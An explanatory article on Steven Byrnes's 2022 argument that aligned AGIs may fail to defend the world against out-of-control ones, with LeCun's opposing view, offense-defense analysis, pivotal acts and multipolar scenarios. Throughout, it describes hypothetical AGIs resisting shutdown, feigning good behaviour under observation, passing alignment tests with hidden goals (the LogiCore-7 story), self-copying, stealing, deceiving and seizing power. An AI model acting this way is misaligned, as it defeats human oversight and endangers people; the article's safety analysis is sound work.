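# Steven Byrnes on whether aligned AGIs could defend the world against out-of-control ones

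## The question Byrnes asked and the view he opposed

*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* is an essay that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 25 October 2022. Several well-known AI researchers have voiced the hope that if some powerful AI systems turn dangerous, other well-behaved ones will stop them, but Byrnes doubted this.

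Byrnes is a physicist by training who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, a nonprofit that funds science. He works on "brain-like AGI", meaning future machines that would learn and plan with algorithms similar to those of the human brain.

Neither the essay nor the comments under it were available for this account. This account relies on Byrnes's later restatements of the argument and comments on it: the opening post of his introductory series on brain-like AGI, as revised in July 2024; two posts from 2023 about the AI researcher Yann LeCun; and a review of his own work written at the end of 2025. Other writers' descriptions of the argument supplement these. None of the quotations come from the 2022 text.

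### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can figure things out and get things done across many domains, as capable people and groups of people can. An AGI may still fail at a problem, and then build a tool for it or find a way around it. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes gives the example of an AGI that could write a business plan, found the company and grow it over some years to a billion dollars of annual revenue, with no human stepping in. He judged that the language models of the time fell far short of this. He also counts a large group of AGIs that work together and exchange ideas as an AGI, so an AGI in his sense can be more like an organisation than a single clever person.

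An aligned AGI reliably tries to do what its designers or users want. Byrnes uses a slightly looser definition, in which an AGI is aligned if it has the motivations its designers intended, even if those are limited to one narrow task, such as inventing a better solar cell. He distinguishes alignment from safety, which depends on what the AGI actually does and whether that leads to a catastrophic accident. The distinction matters for the 2022 question because an AGI can try to protect people and fail.

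An out-of-control AGI pursues goals nobody intended, and its makers can no longer correct it or shut it down. Byrnes thinks one could arise without a malicious programmer. Researchers today train an AI agent, watch what it does, and if they dislike the result, switch it off, change something and train again. He expects this loop to keep working for a good while, with better and better demonstrations and growing profits, until an agent plans well enough to plan around being switched off, much as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. Such an agent might behave well under observation while it gathers resources and copies itself to computers its makers do not control.

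The offense-defense balance describes whether attacking or defending is easier with a given technology and level of resources. If releasing a new virus is cheap and protecting a population from it is slow and expensive, the balance favours the attacker, and a defender with more money and better equipment may still lose.

### LeCun's case for the good AIs

The best-known holder of the hopeful view is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, in 2018. LeCun, then at Meta, defended it in a public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat, meaning one that could end human civilisation or damage it beyond recovery. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against the motion, and Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute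 argued for it. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67% of the audience agreed with the motion before the speeches began.

LeCun put the view most concisely in an earlier interview with The Hub, a Canadian outlet. The interviewer, Rudyard Griffiths, asked about people who would use AI to do terrible things. LeCun answered that countermeasures against bad actors are as old as technology, and that the good people would have more powerful AI because they are "considerably more numerous and well-funded". He pointed to social media, where AI systems already take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

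This answer is about malicious humans. For AGIs that nobody controls, LeCun relied on other claims in the same interview. He said that making AI safe is an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe. Human-level AI will not emerge by surprise, he argued, because engineers will have to build it deliberately, starting with weak systems in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) where they can turn the program off. He also claimed that the machines will have no wish to dominate anyone, since humans and baboons have that wish because they evolved in hierarchies, while orangutans did not and lack it. And if safe AI turns out to be impossible, he said, people will not build it. In this view, out-of-control AGIs will rarely arise, and the stronger AIs on the good side serve as a backstop.

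LeCun had applied the argument to rogue machines some years before, in a 2019 exchange preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had argued there that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off, even if it has no desire for power, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun replied that designers would put protective terms into the machine's objective and could add more when it misbehaved. He said that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack. He also claimed that a second machine, built solely to neutralise an evil one, would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He likened such defensive systems to a police force with jurisdiction over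 AIs only.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who sided with LeCun, proposed "protector robots" at least as well armed as the robots they guard against. Russell called this "frankly terrifying". In his summary, Bengio understood Russell to be worried that the protectors would carry weapons and could be misaligned themselves.

LeCun's claim about the specialised machine applies only if the two machines have similar computing resources, and it treats the contest as a duel. But a defending machine has to notice the rogue system before it can fight it. It also has to keep other people alive, which is harder than surviving the fight. LeCun's 2019 reply addresses neither point, and the 2023 interview adds only that the good side will be larger and richer.

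LeCun has not softened his view since. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported on 1 October that LeCun, who now runs his own company, AMI Labs, has "zero concerns" about human extinction. In the same interview, he blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, according to Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*. Later that month, he told an audience in Seoul that AI takeover is science fiction and that AI improves gradually, field by field, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule over people, as Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24. The remark about sandboxes fits his view of safety as engineering, but it fits less well with the 2023 interview, where he gave the sandbox as one of his reasons not to worry.

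### No good AGIs, or good AGIs that lose

Byrnes has two separate answers to this view. There may be no good AGIs to defend the world, and even if there are, they may lose.

Byrnes (2023) applied the point about missing good AGIs to LeCun's position in *Munk AI debate*, written five days after the event. He traced most of their disagreement to LeCun's belief that he knows, in outline, how to make a human-level AI that stays subservient. Byrnes thinks the same design would yield AIs that pursue their own interests with no regard for people. If he is right, and nobody finds a better design, it does not matter how numerous and well-funded the good people are, because they will have no good AGIs to deploy. He thought that many of LeCun's other arguments would fall away if LeCun accepted this point.

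Byrnes had set out the technical case about seven weeks earlier, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). LeCun's paper sketches a machine with a hard-wired "intrinsic cost" module. At every moment the module outputs a single number that measures discomfort, and the machine plans to keep that number low over the long run. LeCun suggested that pain and hunger should raise the number, and that new experiences, human company and human joy should lower it.

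Byrnes objected first to the selfish terms. If a machine built to avoid a flat battery thinks humans might decline to recharge it, it has a reason to take control of its own power supply, by charming people or bypassing them. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons. The kindness terms would have to outweigh these, and Byrnes argued that nobody knows how to write them.

LeCun's paper gives no code for the kindness terms, so Byrnes guessed how they might work. People watch video from the robot's cameras and label each frame for whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain, or praising the robot. A neural network learns to predict the labels, and its score goes into the cost module. The robot could then get a nearly perfect score by strapping people into beds and keeping them on a heroin drip until, delirious, they thank it for the drip. Byrnes guessed that some failure of this general kind, though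 not necessarily this exact one, was pretty likely, and he saw no strong reason to expect otherwise.

The example reflects a more general difficulty. The network and the "critic", the part of the machine that estimates the future cost of a plan, must both score situations unlike any in their training data. The machine plans by searching a huge range of options for whichever appears to have the lowest cost, and that search will tend to find the cases where the network or the critic is wrong.

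A commenter objected that in LeCun's design the module takes its input from the machine's internal model of the world, not from raw video. Byrnes granted that this might ease the network's problem with unfamiliar situations, but he did not see why it would remove it, and he thought labelling might become much harder. The heroin case is a problem for Byrnes's reconstruction, and LeCun may have had something better in mind. But LeCun told Griffiths that his solution was one "which we haven't built" and that he did not know whether it works. Both men therefore accept that nobody has demonstrated a subservient human-level AI, though they disagree about how much to worry in the meantime. Byrnes particularly fears that researchers might find, and perhaps publish, a way to build powerful self-interested AIs before anyone knows how to build friendly ones that could fight on the human side.

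None of this covers the case in which one laboratory does solve alignment and can build an AGI that reliably does what its operators want. Other laboratories might still not use its method, because they don't know of it, don't believe they need it, or find it slow and expensive. Byrnes also expects some developers to be careless. The world could then contain both aligned and out-of-control AGIs, which is the situation in which LeCun expects the good side to win.

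Byrnes's other answer, which he gives in the introductory series, is that out-of-control AGIs would have asymmetric advantages over good ones, such as a freedom to steal and lie. This claim is about the offense-defense balance, so someone could accept it and still be far more optimistic than Byrnes about the technical problem. Likewise, someone who thinks defense is easy still needs somebody to build the good AGIs. The 2022 essay is part of this second line of argument, in which good AGIs exist but lose.

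### The essay's place in Byrnes's work

Offense and defense are a side topic for Byrnes. He spent the first months of 2022 writing his introductory series, fifteen posts on how brain-like AGI might work and how its makers might control it. Later that year he began a long piece on what people should do with AGI once they have it, mainly to force himself to think the subject through, and he published it in parts. One part dealt with whether AGIs would be conscious, and another was the essay of 25 October. By the end of the year he hoped to write a follow-up about how the comments and correspondence had changed his views.

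The opening post of the series discusses eight objections to worrying about AGI accidents, including that "the good AGIs can stop the bad out-of-control AGIs". When Byrnes revised the post in July 2024, he noted in the changelog that his answer now linked to a later post of his own instead of a post he mostly disagrees with. The changelog doesn't name the later post, but it is presumably the October 2022 essay, which deals with the same objection and came out after the first version of the series. If so, Byrnes still thought the essay was worth linking to almost two years after he published it.

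He was less settled about it than the link suggests. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), his review of the year, Byrnes describes trying to work out why other alignment researchers are more optimistic than he is. He finished two long posts, one on how suddenly AGI would arrive and one on why alignment is hard. He meant a third to cover worlds with many competing AGIs, including the offense-defense balance, and to settle whether the 2022 essay needed changes, but he ended up with a lot of notes and "much lingering confusion". By then he expected a single superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, to rapidly outgrow everything else, which would probably make the contest between many AGIs moot, and he dropped the project. He says in a footnote that he has gone back and forth many times on whether to revise the essay.

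## Why an out-of-control AGI could have the advantage

In one sentence of the opening post of his introductory series, Byrnes lists the advantages an out-of-control AGI could have over good ones. He writes that it could steal resources, manipulate people and institutions with lies and disinformation, and cause wars, pandemics, blackouts and famines. It would also avoid the coordination problem that good AGIs face because the humans behind them have different beliefs and goals. In that sentence, he doesn't weigh these advantages against any the defenders might have, such as a head start or more money.

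The definition of an aligned AGI doesn't rule out stealing or lying, so the restraint has to come from its users, who may have scruples, fear prosecution, or want a livable world after the fight. An out-of-control AGI has no users to restrain it. How much the list matters therefore depends partly on what the users of aligned AGIs would allow them to do.

### Theft

An AGI that escapes its makers may start with very little, perhaps a single server. Byrnes doesn't find this reassuring, because intelligent agents can turn few resources into many, as Warren Buffett and Adolf Hitler did in different ways. An AGI could earn money, legally or not, and gain people's trust, deservedly or not. Unlike a human, it could also copy itself onto computers that it rented or hacked. Each copy would add another worker and make the AGI harder to switch off. Byrnes guesses, without much confidence, that the chips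 already in the world when AGI arrives will be able to run tens to hundreds of millions of AGIs at human speed.

A defending AGI can grow too, but it has to pay for its computers and get permission before it enters anyone else's. This difference compounds, because an out-of-control AGI can use stolen computers to steal more while the defender waits for the ones it bought to arrive.

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a July 2025 post that lists Byrnes's essay among its references, considers a possible countermeasure in which aligned AIs take over the profitable niches of the economy before a hostile AI can use them. But law-abiding AIs can fill only the legal niches, which leaves theft, a lucrative niche that is mostly vacant because it is illegal. Crowding a hostile AI out of the economy also might not prevent a takeover, since a takeover may need only a small economic footprint.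 However, victims of theft tend to notice missing money and overloaded servers, so an AGI that wants to stay hidden has to steal more slowly than it could.

### Deception

An out-of-control AGI can tell each person whatever will win their help. It can make incompatible promises to rival groups or pose as a human employer. Byrnes expects that some people would work for an AGI if it paid well, just as some now work for drug cartels, and that others would never learn who was paying them. An aligned AGI defending against it is much less free to deceive people, because its overseers need to believe its reports. If it deceives outsiders whenever that is useful, its overseers have reason to wonder whether it is deceiving them too.

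Byrnes thinks the larger danger is that people may not know they are in a conflict. He rejects the common objection that an AGI could defeat humanity only if it were smarter than all humans combined, and cites two historical cases. Stalin would have lost at once in a fight against all other Russians, yet he ended up with total control of the country. The native population outnumbered Cortés's men by about 5,000 to one when he landed in Yucatán, yet he came to dominate it. Both men used strategy, charm, propaganda and treachery to avoid facing everyone at the same time. These cases undercut the idea that the larger side wins automatically, but they don't show that an AGI could do what these men did. Stalin rose inside a party that already held power, and an AGI would first have to find its way into a comparable institution.

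When the series first appeared, Max Ra asked in a comment whether Byrnes meant that out-of-control AGIs would have the advantage all things considered. Max Ra expected people to be very hostile to any AGI that nobody had verified as good, and to any that turned out to lie, cheat or steal. Byrnes replied that the answer depends on whether anyone can verify an AGI's goodness, and on whether a bad AGI will misbehave in small, recoverable ways before it does something catastrophic.

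Byrnes would love to see a way to verify an AGI's intentions, but thinks one may be hard or impossible to find. A brain-like AGI would store its knowledge in millions or billions of unlabelled entries that it had learned for itself, so nobody could simply look inside and read its intentions.

On early misbehaviour, Byrnes compares a capable AGI to an adult locked up by a group of eight-year-olds. The adult would be friendly and helpful until someone unlocked the cell, rather than shouting threats through the door. A less capable AGI might try to deceive its trainers and get caught, but the trainers might then penalise that one behaviour and teach it only to avoid detection. Byrnes presents these arguments as reasons for uncertainty and more research, and says they don't settle the matter in favour of pessimism. If Max Ra is right that people will punish detected lies, the out-of-control AGI's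 advantage depends on how long it can go undetected.

### Destruction

Byrnes doesn't think an AGI would need to invent exotic weapons to cause human extinction. He considers it "maybe borderline possible" for someone of human intelligence to do so with existing technology, for example by engineering diseases or using deception to start a nuclear war. He suspects that humanity is still here largely because the most capable and methodical people have not wanted to kill everyone. Some people on remote islands might survive both plague and nuclear winter, but an AGI in command of military drones could seek them out.

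Releasing a second disease wouldn't protect anyone from the first, so a defender has to detect the outbreak, develop a countermeasure and get it to billions of people, possibly during a blackout. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* rates biology as strongly favouring the attacker today. One defense it mentions is a vaccine that spreads from person to person by itself, which might keep up with a fast-moving disease. An attacker needs no approval to release a disease, but it is unclear whether any government would allow such a vaccine or whether the public would accept it.

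An out-of-control AGI may only have to threaten an attack. A government may give in if it believes that refusing will kill millions of people, and it cannot make an equivalent threat against an AGI that keeps copies of itself elsewhere.

But destruction could also hurt the attacker. Byrnes grants that an AGI would at first depend on a working human civilisation for electricity and new chips, so killing everyone would also doom the AGI. He thinks an AGI would be unlikely to do this by accident, though a human who wanted everyone dead could still direct one to. He expects the dependence to last years rather than decades, and thinks an AGI might entrench itself irreversibly in the meantime. While the dependence lasts, a long blackout would hurt the AGI too, so threats and limited attacks would serve it better than a general catastrophe.

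### Coordination

The defending AGIs would belong to different companies, laboratories and governments. Before these owners can act together, they have to agree that there is a threat and decide who will pay and who may enter whose computers. Byrnes's usual example of how such cooperation can fail is the 1970s treaty against biological weapons. The Soviet Union ratified it, then secretly continued its enormous weapons programme, despite broad agreement that such weapons were bad. An intelligent adversary could make agreement even harder by sowing discord, blocking communications and threatening anyone who cooperates.

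Human approval also takes time. Owners who want their defensive AGI to act within seconds have to trust it a great deal, because it must act without asking them. An AI-generated abstract of Byrnes's 2022 essay gives people's lack of trust in good AGIs as one reason those AGIs would fail. The abstract is weak evidence of what Byrnes argues in the essay, but the point fits his other writing, where he expects human scrutiny to slow capable AGIs and make their decisions worse.

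An out-of-control AGI avoids all this if its copies keep the same goals and continue to trust each other. This advantage wouldn't automatically extend to a group of different out-of-control AGIs. If several laboratories each lost control of a different system, those systems would probably have different goals and would have to bargain or fight among themselves. One might report another to humans.

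### What the law lets a defender do

If the restraint on a good AGI comes from its users, they could in principle drop it and let the AGI hack and steal as freely as its opponent. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* explains why they mostly couldn't. A defensive AI acts for people or organisations that have to obey the law and are liable if it does not, so in practice it can't operate outside the law either. The "good AI" in which LeCun puts his hope may therefore have no permission to stop the bad one. (The argument assumes that AIs remain property and that their owners answer for what they do.)

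Human societies already have several kinds of organisation for dealing with hostile people, and a defensive AI could take any of five corresponding legal forms:

- A private security company could protect its clients' systems, but it would have few legal options on anybody else's servers.
- A police force would have wider powers. It could act only once someone had broken a law, though, and only on its own state's territory.
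- An army could act abroad, within the laws of war, but typically not against its own state's citizens or, presumably, their AIs. Another country might treat its intervention as an act of war.
- A security service could work in secret at home and abroad, perhaps outside the local legal framework, with a risk of escalation if anyone found out.
- A sovereign AI, which has taken over the functions of a state, could do whatever the constitution allows. If it did not answer to political leaders, it might need a democratic mandate of its own, and nobody knows whether voters would give it one.

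Some out-of-control AGIs would be hard for either police or armies to stop. If an AGI gained power through persuasion alone and broke no law, the police would have no grounds to intervene. If it ran on servers in an uncooperative country, the police could not reach it, and an army could reach it only by risking war.

A company that realises it has lost control of its AI can ask for help and give the defenders permission to shut it down. But other owners may not believe there is a threat, or may even want their AI to take over because they think it would run the world better. In those cases, perhaps only a police AI could step in, and only after a crime.

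Governments can change laws, and a government that ran a defensive AI itself would have more leeway than a company. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* still treats the legal limits as fairly firm, because looser rules could themselves be dangerous and may be hard to pass while the public does not understand the threat. A powerful AI that broke the law could also provoke a backlash. The paper seems too pessimistic about open emergencies, since states have often suspended ordinary rules quickly in wars and epidemics. The limits probably constrain defenders most before anyone recognises an emergency, which is also when a hidden attacker would be gathering computers and allies.

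### Whether one weak point is enough

Safety engineers often use the "Swiss cheese model", which combines several imperfect layers of protection so that one layer catches what another lets through. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* recommends this approach but also describes how it could fail. Under what the paper calls the "single domain theorem", the whole defense fails if the attacker can beat the defender in just one domain that is sufficient for a takeover. These domains could include hacking, manipulating people and inventing new technology. Creating a sufficiently deadly biological weapon might be enough by itself.

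Despite its name, this is an argument that depends on its assumptions, not a proved result. If "sufficient for takeover" means that winning in one domain decides the outcome whatever happens elsewhere, the conclusion almost follows from the definition. The hard question is whether any such domain exists. An attack with a disease still requires materials, a laboratory, money and probably human helpers, all kept secret. Defenders could notice any of these, even if they have no defense against the disease itself.

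In a fictional example from the post, a logistics AI called LogiCore-7 passes every alignment test while hiding a goal of increasing its own control, then starts copying itself into neighbouring systems. Security monitors detect unusual encrypted traffic to the control systems of partner warehouses, and separate monitors detect how much computing power the AI is using to copy itself. A crisis team combines the alerts and isolates the AI's servers in time. The story shows why an attacker that is unbeatable at one thing could still lose, though it isn't evidence that real monitors would do so well.

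The post presents its estimates for individual domains as speculative. They clearly favour the attacker only in biology and, to a moderate degree, in cybersecurity. Large-scale propaganda is unclear, possibly with an edge for the attacker. The post rates the persuasion of individuals, physical defense and competition for economic niches as uncertain or dependent on context. The single-domain argument holds if just one domain goes badly, and biology looks like the most serious candidate.

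### An illustration with numbers

A simple model shows how much a defense depends on the quality of each layer. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real risk. Suppose an attack has to get through five stages, and the attacker tries it along 20 independent avenues. If the chance of success at each stage is *p*, a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*⁵, and all 20 attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*⁵)²⁰.

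| Chance of success at each stage | One attempt succeeds | All 20 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 16.8% | about 2.5% |
| 50% | 3.1% | about 53% |
| 30% | 0.24% | about 95% |

If the attacker has a 70% chance of getting through each stage, the defenders stop about five in six attempts but almost certainly fail to stop all 20. This is the usual argument for the attacker's advantage, since a single success is enough for the attacker to win. But if the chance is 30% per stage, all 20 attempts will probably fail. Whether the number of attempts outweighs the difficulty of getting through every stage depends on *p*, which nobody knows for real attacks by an AGI.

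The model also assumes that the attempts are independent, but real attempts would often be correlated. If all 20 avenues depend on the same trick, they succeed or fail together and amount to one attempt. When the attacker has a 70% chance of passing each stage, this raises the defenders' chance of stopping everything from 2.5% to about 83%. Correlation between the stages of a single attempt helps the attacker instead, so five layers that all rely on the same monitoring software may offer little more protection than one. If one flaw lets an attacker who passes the first layer pass the rest, each attempt succeeds 30% of the time even in the table's most favourable row for the defenders, and their chance of stopping all 20 falls from 95% to less than 0.1%.

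The model also leaves out learning. Suppose the attempts come one after another, and the defenders learn enough from the first failed attempt to cut the attacker's chance of success at each stage from 70% to 30%. The attacker's overall chance of success then drops from about 97% to about 21%, most of which comes from the first attempt. The attacker may learn from its failures too, which would raise its overall chance again.

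How much the defenders can learn depends on when out-of-control AGIs attack. Byrnes expects competent ones to behave like people planning a coup, who usually wait until they can reasonably expect irreversible success. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* considers early, risky attacks plausible, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model which expects its makers to replace it within months may have to strike as soon as it has any chance of winning. Defenders could study failed attacks by impatient AGIs, but a patient one might give them no warning before its best attempt.

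## What the argument implies for pivotal acts and a world with many AGIs

Several writers on AI risk conclude that the only reliable defense against an out-of-control AGI is to prevent anyone from building one. They call a single decisive step that does this a pivotal act.

### Preventing the attacker

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives "pivotal act" its usual meaning, a large task, performed with a powerful AGI, that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. His stock example is burning all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this. He uses it to show roughly how much power the real act would take, because every real candidate is outside what people find politically acceptable to discuss.

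Byrnes starts from a scenario in which a superintelligence emails DNA sequences to a company that ships back proteins, then persuades or bribes someone to mix them in a beaker. The mixture becomes a tiny factory for machines small enough to enter the bloodstream, and everyone dies in the same second. A well-funded defender is no better off than a poor one against such an attack.

In his view, restraint by the leading laboratory and other strong actors only postpones the problem, unless progress in both chips and algorithms stops everywhere. He supposes that two years after the first actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A weak, safe AI doesn't help, because it leaves everyone else free to build a dangerous one. An AI that could stop everyone else would be powerful enough to kill everyone if its makers got its design wrong.

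If nobody can repel the attack, and somebody will eventually build the attacker, then someone has to prevent the attacker from being built. This argument skips at least one possibility, that defenders act after a hostile AGI exists but before it has the resources to do much harm. They would have to recognise its hostility early, though, and Byrnes expects a capable AGI to hide it.

Prevention also doesn't have to come from one laboratory. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* agrees with Yudkowsky that weak AIs can't achieve it, but favours reaching the same outcome through a process distributed among many parties, because of how laboratories and militaries would behave towards each other if one laboratory planned to act alone. For example, a company that expects a rival to wreck its chips has good reason to hurry and to hide its work.

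### When prevention is necessary

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) credits Eli Tyre with a more systematic version of this reasoning. Tyre asked which features of the nanotechnology story make a pivotal act necessary and found three.

One is that attack beats defense. If microscopic defenses were as easy to build as microscopic weapons, people could build the defenses and wait.

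Another assumption is that intelligence matters more than resources. Tyre imagines two AIs fighting with fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other of 150, and asks how many extra drones the weaker one needs to compensate. If it needs only a few, then humans and less intelligent aligned AIs, who start out controlling most of the world's resources, can hold off a smarter enemy. If no realistic number is enough, then even a slightly less intelligent side will lose.

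The last is cost. The weapon in the story costs a few hundred dollars. Nuclear weapons also favour the attacker, but they require scarce uranium and a complicated programme, which has helped limit them to about nine states. A ban has some chance of working when a weapon is expensive and its development is obvious.

Tyre combines these features into one condition. A pivotal act is necessary if powerful AIs in conflict end up relying on a technology that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that somebody can develop and use either cheaply or without being noticed. Otherwise, as LeCun hopes, many roughly aligned AIs could defeat even the strongest system, as long as that system is not far ahead of the next best and the AIs don't collude.

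Tyre thinks the condition probably holds, because the attacker chooses where to fight. As in the single-domain argument, one kind of conflict that favours the attacker may be enough. An AI that is clever but poor could start in a field where cleverness decides the outcome, then use its winnings to become strong in others. Tyre also suggests that each new generation of AI scientists may open up new technologies within months, and each of these could shift the advantage, so a world that favours defenders when the first AI scientists arrive may not favour them a year later.

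However, a single technology has to satisfy both halves of the condition. If the only devastating weapon takes a visible industrial effort, and defenders can cope with all the cheap ones, the condition fails and a treaty might be enough.

A reader of Tyre's argument objected that weapons that strongly favour the attacker seem to be rare. Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine and still failed to crush it. Even a weapon with a large advantage may decide only one part of a war, as with German submarines in the Atlantic. Tyre was unsure what to make of this, but offered two possible explanations. The first is that aggressors usually want to conquer or take something, whereas Russia's nuclear weapons would be enough if it wanted to annihilate Ukraine. The second is that people may mostly remember evenly matched conflicts, because lopsided ones end quickly or never begin.

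Under the first explanation, the answer depends on what an AGI wants. An AGI that still needs power stations and chip factories has the same reason as a conqueror to leave them intact. The second explanation could explain why history contains few one-sided weapons, but it isn't evidence that many exist.

Even if Tyre's condition fails, the world might not be safe. He describes a case in which nanotechnology doesn't work, computer networks are well defended, and people easily detect manipulation. An AI could still spend months or years beating the stock market or selling better products, then attack once it had more resources as well as more intelligence than its opponents.

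### Many AGIs that follow orders

Herd worries mainly about AGIs that do what people tell them. He expects the first AGIs to be like this, partly because people in charge of AI projects like power and partly because obedience looks easier to build than good values. He also expects a fairly slow takeoff, in which the first AGI can't melt the world's GPUs with tiny robots. It would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor the world for new ones. That could fail or escalate to nuclear war, so its owners may not dare to try. In that case AGIs spread, and eventually many people own one that can improve itself without human help.

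Then someone orders an AGI to hide, build self-replicating factories, improve itself and take over. The factories could be underground, or far from Earth if necessary. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, even though all would do better if nobody did. In his version there is only one round, the number of players keeps growing, and the first to attack probably wins.

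The risk of such an attack depends heavily on the number of AGI owners. Suppose, for illustration, that each owner independently has a 1% chance per year of ordering one. With nine owners, an attack is about 9% likely in any one year and about 60% likely within ten years. With 100 owners, it is 63% likely in the first year. Herd gives no such figures, but he thinks humanity could survive a handful of government-controlled superintelligences, though not indefinitely.

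One of the more hopeful commenters pointed out that everyone involved would have superhuman advice, so if a cooperative approach were clearly better for most of them, their AIs would tell them. Herd hoped this was right but wasn't sure that such an approach exists. Another commenter thought that only biotechnology favours the attacker so strongly, and that defenders with AGIs could multiply their resources just as fast. Herd replied that decent people would hesitate to turn the moon over to military production, while the worst actor would not, and so would start multiplying its resources first. He also thought physics favours the attacker, since releasing a lot of energy is easier than withstanding it, but he conceded that the real balance is unknown.

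One commenter saw a contradiction between Herd's claims that a pivotal act would be difficult and that the first to attack probably wins. An attacker who wins for good has prevented anyone from building a rival AGI, so the attack was itself a pivotal act. If a pivotal act is too hard, the attacker can't stop new AIs from appearing and displacing it.

Herd agreed that the same capabilities would serve both purposes, but he worried about who would use them. People with scruples tend to put off anything that risks mass destruction, which leaves the first move to someone worse, and the delay may make the eventual act bloodier. The disagreement is partly about words, because Herd uses "pivotal act" only for a good act. Yudkowsky's definition also includes a tyrant's takeover if it prevents a world-destroying AGI. On that definition the commenter's point stands, but the survivors may have to live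 under the tyrant.

The discussion changed Herd's forecast. In a later edit, he wrote that the danger now seemed so obvious that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before AGIs capable of full self-improvement spread. He hoped they would declare a global moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits widely. A commenter doubted that anyone would act, arguing that companies would have to break the law and show no sign of planning to. The commenter added that the United States did not stop the Soviet atomic project before it produced a bomb.

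In a footnote, Herd lists Byrnes's 2022 essay among works that reach similar conclusions. He says it focuses on near-term, "fully vicious" attacks in which misaligned AGIs mainly try to trigger full nuclear exchanges, before society and its networks have been hardened. He considers this less likely than his own scenario because he expects instruction-following to mostly work and the first groups with AGIs to avoid apocalyptic attacks. That reasoning applies less well to the tenth group to get AGIs, and Byrnes worries about careless developers in particular. Herd and Byrnes mainly disagree about who would start the conflict, and Herd is hardly more confident than Byrnes that the defenders would win.

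### Drastic remedies and the problem of permission

The AI-generated abstract of Byrnes's essay also lists three drastic remedies:

- preventing the creation of all AGIs by force
- using friendly but non-corrigible AGIs to defend against bad ones
- building a massive defense system against all AGIs after one has caused a catastrophe

According to the abstract, better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to be enough to defend against out-of-control AGIs. It also describes the drastic remedies as unlikely, because safe and sufficiently powerful AGIs are hard to build and responsible people would be reluctant to use them aggressively.

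In 2025 Byrnes wrote that he saw only two plausible ways to use AI to make the world safe from AI, and the first two remedies resemble them. One was a pivotal act, and the other was very powerful AIs with good motivations that do what they think best instead of straightforwardly following instructions. The third remedy depends on luck, since the catastrophe would have to be bad enough to change people's minds but still leave a civilisation that can build the system.

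A non-corrigible defender wouldn't have to wait for human approval, and an enemy couldn't stop it by deceiving or threatening its overseers. But if its makers gave it the wrong goals, they couldn't correct it, and it would become an out-of-control AGI itself.

Owners could compromise by authorising some actions in advance, such as isolating infected servers, while keeping the power to shut the AGI down. This would speed up those responses, but a more intelligent opponent would probably do something the owners hadn't foreseen.

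It may also be hard to build an AGI that both cares about protecting the world and accepts shutdown. In an 80,000 Hours interview, the alignment researcher Max Harms proposes making deference to humans an AI's only objective, with no moral values, because other goals give it reasons to resist shutdown. An AGI that wants to defend the world has such a reason whenever its overseers try to switch it off during a fight. Harms's version would not resist, but it would also obey a bad owner, and Herd fears a world full of obedient AGIs.

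A commenter on Herd's post described how a defender with good values could end up fighting the public. If it correctly decided that it must sabotage dangerous AI projects, but most people didn't believe in the danger, they would be furious and try to shut it down. It would then have to give up its mission or fight them. Herd would rather start with an obedient AGI. In his best case, good people use it to carry out a pivotal act and then to work out how to give an AI stable good values. That plan depends heavily on who controls the first AGI.

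### If superintelligence arrives suddenly

Byrnes expects a much faster takeoff than Herd does, for reasons he gave in the first of the two long posts he finished in 2025. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, and that someone will eventually discover a far more efficient kind of learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human cortex. He guesses that once such an AI does anything impressive, superintelligence will take at most about 30 more person-years of research and arrive within two years. It might even emerge within a single training run.

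Byrnes also expects AGI to need very little computing power. He guesses that a human-level AGI could run, and even be trained, on something like one gaming graphics card. In practice, he expects developers to use perhaps ten data-centre chips and finish training in a couple of weeks.

This would make a ban very hard to enforce. Byrnes thinks that once the method is known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence, so knowing where all the giant data centres were would help governments only marginally. A commenter on Herd's post suggested making new AI chips that stop working without a regular supply of certificates from an international body. The commenter conceded that this fails if one actor could gather enough existing chips to run an AGI that does fast, independent research, which many actors could do if Byrnes is right about computing power.

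A sudden takeoff would also give the makers of the first aligned AGI less time to use their lead. If their method leaked, rivals might need only weeks of training to catch up. Byrnes thinks that even if the leading group kept its method secret and spent its lead on safety tests, it could slow takeoff by months at best. During those months, though, its AGI could be far more capable than any other. The first group might therefore find a pivotal act easier, but it would have little time to check that its AGI is aligned.

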